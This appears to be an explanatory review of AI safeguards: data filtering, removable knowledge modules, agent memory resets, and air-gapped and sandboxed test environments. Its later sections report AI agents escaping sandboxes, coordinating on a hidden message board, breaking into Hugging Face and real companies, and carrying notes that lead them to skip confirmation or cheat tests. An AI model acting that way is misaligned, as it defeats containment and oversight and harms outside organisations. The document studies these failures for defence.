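Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The table gives percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests.

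| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters did little or no harm to general ability, but the two biology tests give different estimates of how much knowledge they removed. On the harder test, the model with the strong filter scored at the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the same model kept (35.4 − 25) / (43.0 − 25), or about 58%, of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. It may have used clues in the wording of the options or worked out some answers from ordinary biology, but we can't tell which from the scores. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the harder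 test, so the filters had little knowledge to remove.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier safeguards that developers had added to finished models. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on dangerous biology, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

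O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining isn't much in absolute terms. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the main obstacle for a malicious person would be finding good text to train on. Other researchers had already collected the text used in their experiment, but text about real weapons would be harder to get.

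O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping this would make the models even harder to retrain than filtering alone did. It brought no clear benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers speculate that even incorrect text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

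### Leaving out words

Dropping whole documents is crude because a long, otherwise harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences, and a filter must either keep them or lose the article. A model can learn even from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security. They then either kept the medical tokens in the model's input without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

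They measured the effect by estimating how much computing a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computing they had used if the filtering replaced medical tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion.

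The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When asked ordinary health questions, they were at least ten times less likely than the unfiltered model to answer correctly. They still produced answers, one of which began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

A patient who believed that answer would be worse off than one who got no answer, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject also needs to learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford expected this to be difficult, because earlier studies had found that models with less exposure to abusive text were worse at recognizing it. But after some training in refusal, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing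 noticeably more of the other requests. Apparently it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removes more useful text, and they then need a larger model to make up for the loss.

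### Building a removable part

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it does from any other document. Knowledge localization is meant to reduce the harm from such mistakes. The model trains on everything, including the dangerous material, but the developers control which weights that material can change.

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). A training program uses gradients to adjust each of a model's weights, and gradient routing blocks some gradients depending on the text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to one chosen place in several of its layers. What it learned about Oregon, Texas and Sacramento ended up there too, although the researchers had directed only "California". They call this absorption, and it is the main reason to prefer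 localization to filtering, because a few labelled examples can draw related knowledge into the same place.

Another experiment, on virology, used 20 labelled words and a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the chosen part increased the model's prediction error more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on dangerous biology (by 1.69). A short period of repair training brought the error on ordinary text almost back to normal. Even after further training on two of the biology documents, the error on dangerous biology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

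Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia:

1. Before training, they reserved a small part of every layer for biology. This consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which pick out relevant earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the layer's other processing.
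2. They sorted the articles into three groups: biology, a sample labelled as other subjects, and a large unlabelled group.
3. When the model read a biology article, it used all its weights, but the training program blocked the gradients to every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights could learn from the article.
4. When it read an article from the labelled sample of other subjects, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
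5. When it read an unlabelled article, training went ahead as usual and could change any weight.
6. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

In the simplest form of training, a weight changes by −η · δ_i · x_j after each example. Step 3 in effect adds a switch:

ΔW_ij = −η · s_ij · δ_i · x_j

where s_ij is 1 for weights in the reserved part and 0 for all others. A sentence about frogs can then no longer shift the weights that the model uses for sentences about bread.

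Some unlabelled articles will contain biology, so step 5 could teach some of it to the other weights. But once the reserved part can predict biology, it reduces the error on those articles too, which leaves less for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, even when nothing forced it to.

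They then hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which means that less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

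For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same level, so a high figure means a large loss of knowledge. A negative figure means the model improved.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
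|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to related subjects than the broad filter, but it was the only method that made the model worse at everything else. The filtered models improved on other subjects because they were trained on history and geography in place of biology. A 5% cost would be five million dollars on a hundred-million-dollar training run.

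The removed biology knowledge was about as hard to restore as if the model had never seen it. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as the model trained with the broad filter and seven times as many as the model treated with RMU. Some of the knowledge came back quickly at first, so part of the removal was probably superficial.

### A rack of modules

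The nearest thing to HAL's memory modules appeared in 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each layer of a language model a large core and four small modules. The modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. For an input x, the layer calculates

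core(x) + s₁ · virology(x) + s₂ · cybersecurity(x) + s₃ · nuclear(x) + s₄ · Lisp(x)

where each s is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches allow 16 combinations from a single training run. A developer who relied on filtering would have to train a separate model for each combination.

The model with 800 million weights matched one trained on filtered data in the knowledge it kept and lost. Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, switching off a module removed more knowledge of its subject, while the effect on other subjects stayed small. The removed knowledge was also harder to restore by retraining than knowledge removed by unlearning, but the researchers retrained on only about half a million tokens and expect that more would bring part of it back.

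An operator can switch off the module that holds virology knowledge while the rest of the model keeps working, and switch it on again later. This is more selective than Bowman's shutdown of HAL, whose whole mind fades. But developers must choose the subjects before training and label some text for each, whereas Bowman could act on a computer that was already running.

The modules also hold knowledge of subjects, which wasn't what made HAL dangerous. It could have killed the crew without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that withholding data can keep a model from learning precise facts that appear in few documents, but not from developing tendencies such as abusiveness, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Filtering abusive text had not consistently made models harder to misuse.

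Cloud and colleagues separated two behaviours in a very small network. It played a game on a grid of 25 squares, where they wanted it to reach one kind of square and avoid another. They could steer it by using only the part that had learned the desired behaviour, even when they had labelled few of the games. However, they needed some labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, which HAL's crew did not have before HAL began killing them.

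A reserved part can also store knowledge poorly. Before Shilov and colleagues removed anything, their masked Wikipedia model was so weak in biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85% less computing. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30%, but the removal then took out somewhat less knowledge. A developer who wants to sell the full model to hospitals and a restricted one to everybody else would have to compromise between how well the full model knows biology and how much of that knowledge can be removed.

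### Looking it up

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant summary in the context window. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

What filtering can guarantee therefore depends on network access. If a filtered model works offline and its stored pages also leave out the subject, it can learn about the subject only from people. If it has a live search tool, it can look the subject up. The same is true of a model whose developers have removed a module. Filtering and disconnection work better together, but neither prevents a user from pasting in a document about the subject.

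O'Brien and colleagues reply that a search tool adds little danger, because anyone who can give one to a model can also search for themselves. This is fair when the answer is on one page that a layperson can follow, but less convincing when it is spread over forty technical papers, because people now use agents to find, combine and explain such papers.

Making a model look things up still has the advantage that a company can check the text of its search requests and any documents pasted in, whereas knowledge in the weights leaves no trace until the model uses it. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a very capable model might work around a filter, but would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give monitoring programs more to detect.

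O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text. This made it much harder for the models to use the summaries. But no combination they tested worked against someone who could both retrain the model and supply the information.

### Knowledge with two uses

Much of what a filter removes is useful. Vaccine research and weapons research draw on some of the same virology, and people who defend computer systems need to know how they are attacked. Filters also remove harmless documents by mistake. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous.

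Better classifiers would reduce that waste, but they can't help with a paper that is useful to a vaccine designer and a terrorist for the same reason. Roland and colleagues would give trusted users a model with the relevant modules switched on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone the filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database on the subject. The model's ability to use supplied text would then be an advantage, and the company could update or withdraw the database without retraining the model.

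Both arrangements depend on a company running the model and knowing who its customers are. If the company publishes the weights instead, it must delete the modules first, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch the modules on. The public version would then lack the helpful virology as well. That loss seems acceptable for a small and very dangerous subject, but not for one like chemistry, which millions of students and workers use every day.

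### Working out what is missing

Bostrom doubted that withholding facts would keep a superintelligence ignorant, because it could infer them from other facts. Cloud and colleagues similarly worry that, with ordinary filtering, a model might learn enough from general biology to reconstruct what the filter took out, and that removing general biology too would make the model useless to biologists.

The experiments offer some indirect evidence against this, at least for small models. If larger models were better at working out the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects, filtering should affect them less. Rathi and Radford found that the effect instead grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion.

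But none of these experiments tested whether a highly capable model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. They mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions, and many of the questions were about facts nobody could deduce, such as what a particular experiment found. Such facts are more like the password in *Neuromancer* than a principle of chemistry. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a few more in the context window. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion weights.

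*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, rather than dangerous text, and found that sufficiently large models could extract useful information even from very noisy data. If that also holds for dangerous subjects, a large model might learn a good deal from scraps of text that would teach a small model nothing.

A direct test would compare two large models, identical except for the filter, and give both plenty of time to reason offline about problems in the filtered subject. The need to train an advanced model twice is probably the main reason to expect a long wait for the result.

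### From small models to large ones

The largest filtered model in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, and the largest with selective gradient masking had 254 million. Shilov and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems and their results as a proof of concept. Both they and the team of Rathi and Radford removed harmless subjects because their models were too small to do anything dangerous enough to measure.

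Another reason for caution is that studies disagree about how well filtering resists retraining. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model with about a billion weights, trained without medical documents, caught up with an unfiltered model after only 100,000 tokens of medical text. Also training the model away from medicine raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the original training. In the Wikipedia experiment, catching up took at least 85 million tokens.

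These figures aren't directly comparable. Each measures the gap to an unfiltered model, which is easy to close if that model knew little. But a developer who had read only *Deep Ignorance* would expect far more protection than *DETER* found. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is discouraging too. It examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of human writing, and finds that people can reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. It recommends other safeguards, such as controlling who can use the models and the data.

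Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in short retraining runs the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, although neither model's knowledge had changed beforehand. If this is right, slow relearning is weak evidence that knowledge is absent, and a developer can't use it to certify that a model is safe to publish. A filtered model would still lack the knowledge until somebody retrained it, which matters most for models that stay on a company's own computers.

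Developers already filter their training data to some extent, but outsiders can rarely judge how well. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific about a newer model. The model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training, and deferred filters for individual harms to future models.

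## Studies of what an AI agent keeps between tasks

Developers can also clear what an AI system gathers while people use it, much as Finch erased the Machine's memory every midnight in *Person of Interest*. This is much easier than unlearning, because the information is usually text stored outside the model's weights. But an agent may work less well without it, and copies may exist elsewhere.

### How a note gets back into the context window

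*Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a typical arrangement. The agent has a folder of files. To read or change one, it sends a request to the program a developer has built around the model. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text. The developer decides where to store the files, such as on a laptop or in a company database.

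Suppose an agent answers letters from a shop's customers and saves a file about refunds. A week later it starts a new session with none of that work in its context window. An automatic instruction makes it look through its folder first, so it opens the refund file. The file's text is now in the context window, where it can affect the reply just as the customer's letter can. The same instruction warns the agent that its context window may be reset at any moment and that it could lose anything it hasn't written down. This is sensible advice for long projects, but it also encourages the agent to save things that a reset is supposed to remove.

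OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT draws on saved memories, past chats, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct or delete it, but the summary may leave things out. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, or vice versa. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a medical diagnosis may have to delete both the memory and the chat, remove any file that mentions the diagnosis and disconnect an email account. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

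OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off. Some of the information could end up in a later model's weights. Some experimental agents update their weights as they work. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this makes it much harder to trace or delete a single record. Clearing such an agent's memory would amount to unlearning and have the same problems.

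### DeChant's risks and principles

The computer scientist Chad DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, considered what might happen as agents got better at remembering their own past. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as a trip to Paris, as opposed to general facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. DeChant describes four risks:

- **Deception.** An agent that hides something for weeks has to keep track of both what it did and what it told people.
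- **Unwanted retention.** A household robot might remember private conversations and reveal them to an employer or a government.
- **Unpredictability.** A robot that has seen its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat for some, without understanding that the owner had asked first.
- **Situational awareness.** An agent might learn when safety checks happen and what they cover, and behave differently at other times.

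The main argument for memory resets is that they make deception and situational awareness harder. An agent whose memory is erased every day can't compare this week's inspection with last week's, and has trouble continuing a plan it no longer knows about. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold. An agent with web access can look up most facts, but people don't normally publish records of its past actions.

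The argument is plausible, but DeChant had little direct evidence for it. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude kind of memory, but it also lets a model reason before it acts, so the result is weak evidence about memory that lasts from one session to the next.

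DeChant doesn't recommend abolishing memory. He proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete memories.
3. Users should be able to isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

Claude's memory files fit the first three principles fairly well but not the fourth, because the agent can rewrite, rename and delete them. A developer could change this by making the surrounding program refuse such requests. People would then have to correct every outdated note themselves, which they might not keep up for long.

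The first argument against resets comes from the first principle. People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need records to find out what happened and why, and a reset that deletes those records leaves less to inspect. But a developer can keep a full log for people and still start the agent with an empty folder each day, which preserves most of the benefit for monitoring. The agent would still lose corrections. If a user tells it on Monday never to email a certain client, somebody has to tell it again on Tuesday or put the rule in its standing instructions.

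### Harmless notes with harmful effects

DeChant's risks of deception and evasion mostly concern agents with bad aims. Newer experiments have found that memory can cause harm even when an agent has no bad aims. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious simulated task, in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

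In less than 1% of trials without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one example, an agent sent $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account.

Part of the problem was how the agents wrote the notes. A user who had waived confirmation for one clean-up became, in one note, a user who "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in the original situation, c₀, and harmful in every other. If the note leaves out that condition, an agent that follows it exactly does harm at the rate

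P(x ≠ c₀)

which is the probability that a later task x is not of the original kind. If one task in ten is a routine clean-up, the agent goes wrong on the other nine. A more careful note would help, but not completely. Giving the agents the raw transcript of the first session, which contained the user's exact words, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%.

The breadth of a note didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so a person who read all the notes could still misjudge the risk. This weakens the argument that people can inspect memory and correct it.

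The effect also varied by model. On a coding test that agents could pass only by cheating, notes from earlier, legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, rose only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models and designed the payment-style scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the rates don't estimate how often these effects occur in offices. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that memory also caused problems in another family of models. Harmful requests to an agent built on Qwen3-Coder succeeded 0.6% of the time before it accumulated memories and 20.6% afterward.

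The amount of memory also matters. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through one person's messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its violations, such as leaking private information, added up over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the emails, the researchers saved a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests.

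With the requests held constant, violations caused by memory still tended to increase as the memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a system that used only recent material. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so the trend is more informative than the rates. They also counted only cases where the agent committed a violation with memory and behaved safely without it, so they would have missed cases where memory prevented a violation. However, a separate comparison of all violations also showed more with memory.

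A developer may therefore get much of the benefit by keeping only recent notes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on what an agent writes, how long notes are kept, when the agent can retrieve them and how they are deleted. Anthropic's documentation suggests deleting files that have not been opened for a long time. This saves space, but it would never remove a note that the agent reads every day and misapplies.

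### What an agent loses by forgetting

Developers have reason to publish favourable figures for memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer testimonial that memory made checking documents 30% faster. In 2025 Anthropic also reported an internal test on searching for information, which combined the memory tool with context editing, a feature that clears old material out of the context window during a session.

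For an independent test, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems series of related problems. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and should need fewer searches as it learns what the labels mean. The researchers ran each system once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem, then calculated

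gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

In *MemoryArena* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues built tasks whose later steps can't be done properly without the earlier ones. An agent might buy a television in one session and, in a later one, have to choose a stand that fits it. *Leto* (2026) uses these tasks to test a new memory system of the same name against an agent with no memory.

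| Test | Task | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searching for information | Agent with neither tool | 39% better with both tools, 29% better with context editing alone |
| Asawa and colleagues | Six subjects, from programming to sales forecasts | Same system, starting afresh each time | Gain of 25.4% for the best system |
| *Leto* | First of six related purchases | Agent with no memory | 1.3 points |
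| *Leto* | Sixth of six related purchases | Agent with no memory | 7.3 points |
| *Leto* | Eighth question in a chain of searches | Agent with no memory | About 14 points |

These losses are smaller than one might expect. In Anthropic's test, most of the improvement came from context editing, which clears things out of the context, and adding the memory tool improved performance by only about another 8% (1.39/1.29). The shopping figures may slightly overstate the benefit of memory. An agent making its first purchase has no earlier one to remember, so the 1.3-point difference on first purchases probably reflects chance or some other difference between the systems.

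A memory system can also be worse than a simple record. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' test kept its whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad it had to update itself did less well, with a gain of 18.2%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that a badly managed memory can eventually leave an agent worse off than having no memory.

How much a reset hurts an agent's performance depends on the task. It makes no difference when the agent is converting recipes, but a large one when it must match a seventh purchase to the previous six. The harm will probably also grow as agents get better at using what they remember. Even with Leto, agents completed only about 18% of the task chains, so they have plenty of room to improve. Developers who lose little by resetting agents today may be much less willing to do so in two years.

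### Copies outside the memory

Deleting a memory may not remove the information from a running agent, which may already have used it in a summary or a plan. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record did not change how often agents leaked the information, which was 86% to 100% of the time. To be sure of removing it, the operator would also have to end the session.

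Ending an agent's session does not erase what it has written elsewhere. Finch's Machine used printouts and typists, and an ordinary agent has files, emails, calendars and code comments. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful goals and found that later agents, which had not been given those goals, acted on them in 71% of runs with a memory tool. Without the tool, the figure was 11%, because files still persisted. The researchers compare memory to the message board that agents improvised in separate tests at OpenAI in July 2026.

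The fall from 71% to 11% is the best evidence that removing memory can interrupt a harmful plan. But the researchers had supplied the goals, so the result doesn't show how often agents would form such plans themselves. There also seems to be no controlled study showing that regular resets reduce harmful behaviour by agents in everyday use. The experiments run with and without memory all used simulated or specially prepared tasks, and most tested for mistakes rather than long-term schemes.

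How much a reset achieves therefore depends on where the agent can write and what it can read later. In a test environment, the operators can restore the whole computer to its original state after each task, as Babcock and colleagues recommended, and block connections to anything outside it. This is much harder when the agent does useful work, because the results have to be kept. An agent that maintains a company's software will read the same code tomorrow, including anything it wrote there today. Even if the company clears the agent's notes every night, it has to keep the code, because that is the work it paid for.

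## The record of isolated computers and of AI test environments

In 2026, several AI companies found that test environments they thought they had cut off from the internet were not, even though a test environment should be easier to isolate than an office. Operators of industrial plants and military networks had discovered the same kind of mistake years earlier, with far simpler programs.

### The gap at Natanz

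Iran kept the computers that controlled its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet. A malicious program called Stuxnet reached them anyway and damaged centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and outside analysts generally think Stuxnet was the reason. A Belarusian security company discovered the program in June 2010. Most investigators believe the United States and Israel wrote it, although neither government has officially said so.

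The cause was generally people carrying data. Investigators traced the earliest known infections to five organizations in Iran, and someone who dealt with the plant probably carried the program in unknowingly on a removable drive. That person was more like Thornhill's typists than Vinge's masters, because nobody had to persuade the carrier.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers couldn't steer the program once it was inside, so they had to learn in advance exactly what equipment the plant used and write their whole plan into the program. Very few organizations could have done that. An AI agent already inside a closed network has less trouble, since it can plan on the spot. It would still have to get something out, but people who carry drives in usually carry them out too. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected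 with Stuxnet, some 40% of them outside Iran.

In 2008 a removable drive carried malware onto classified American military computers, and the Pentagon banned such drives for over a year.

Upkeep also weakens isolation. A computer with no connection doesn't receive security updates, so somebody has to check each update, carry it across the gap and install it. Delaying this leaves known flaws open, but doing it promptly means carrying more things across. Staff may also connect a cable temporarily to save time and forget to remove it. In 2011 Sean McGurk, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies his teams had never found a control network completely separate from the office network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two.

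The US standards agency, NIST, therefore advises operators of industrial systems to combine separate networks with limits on removable drives, monitoring inside the network and a plan for recovery, rather than rely on an air gap alone.

### Language models on isolated networks

Some isolated government computers now run language models. Cobazpost's blog post *Classified frontier* (2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, intended for a supercomputer on an air-gapped classified network.

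Smaller models are easier to run on isolated computers. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download and run offline. According to Spider's Web's *OpenAI ma model dla wojska. W USA już z niego korzystają* (2025), a company called EdgeRunner AI trained one of them further on US Army documents, and the Army and Air Force began testing the result as an assistant for soldiers and analysts. The models handled only text and sometimes made things up.

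The air gap in these cases protects the government's secrets from outsiders, much as Galactica's separate computers protected the ship, and contains the AI only as a by-product. It also doesn't protect analysts from the invented facts, since they can still read a wrong answer on an isolated computer.

These deployments show that a language model can be useful with no connection, but delivering a finished model is the easiest case because the weights cross the air gap once and then stay the same. The failures of 2026 happened during training and testing, when researchers constantly change the code, data and tasks and need the results back.

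### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes with no internet access. In early 2026 the agents could still reach one internal service, which they needed for installing software and which had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and judged it sound, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents found previously unknown flaws in this service. On May 12 one agent used the service to leave a note for other agents, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet through it.

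An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not realize what was happening. They stepped in only after the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and, almost by accident, erased the notes that served as the agents' shared memory. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

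The agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks that required them to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. Some looked for help on outside systems instead. From July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the incident also affected four other services. OpenAI's security alarms led to an investigation on July 19, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

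METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently with the safety group Redwood Research. In August it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI found that some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was wrong and left it alone. Others hesitated but went ahead when another agent told them to. The container had failed for all of them, so only each agent's own behavior still limited the harm.

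The agents don't seem to have wanted freedom for its own sake. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Many of the agents already had the answer. They carried on because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, and METR concluded that learning how the scoring worked was the main motive for the attack. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores. Years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which an AI tampers with the computer that keeps its *Super Mario Brothers* score.

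OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it normally uses with customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring.

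Testing models without safeguards shows what they can do when someone removes the safeguards, but it leaves the container as the only protection. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, bluntly criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the overloaded service without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. The container had previously unknown flaws that the agents could exploit, and it was also poorly maintained.

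### Anthropic's open environments

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic, the machines were online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The models were looking for secret information on a fictional company's computers, and when they came across real computers, they mostly treated those as part of the exercise.

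| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of live data. It recognized that the system was real but continued. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of the idea. |
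| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped. |

In these cases, wrongly believing that the models were contained was probably worse than having no containment. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if they had been told in their instructions that they were online. The staff presumably would have too, since they would not knowingly order a model with live internet access to break into something.

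Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that interpretation. It fits the Mythos run and the research model fairly well, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model identified the target as real in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Only the newest model stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

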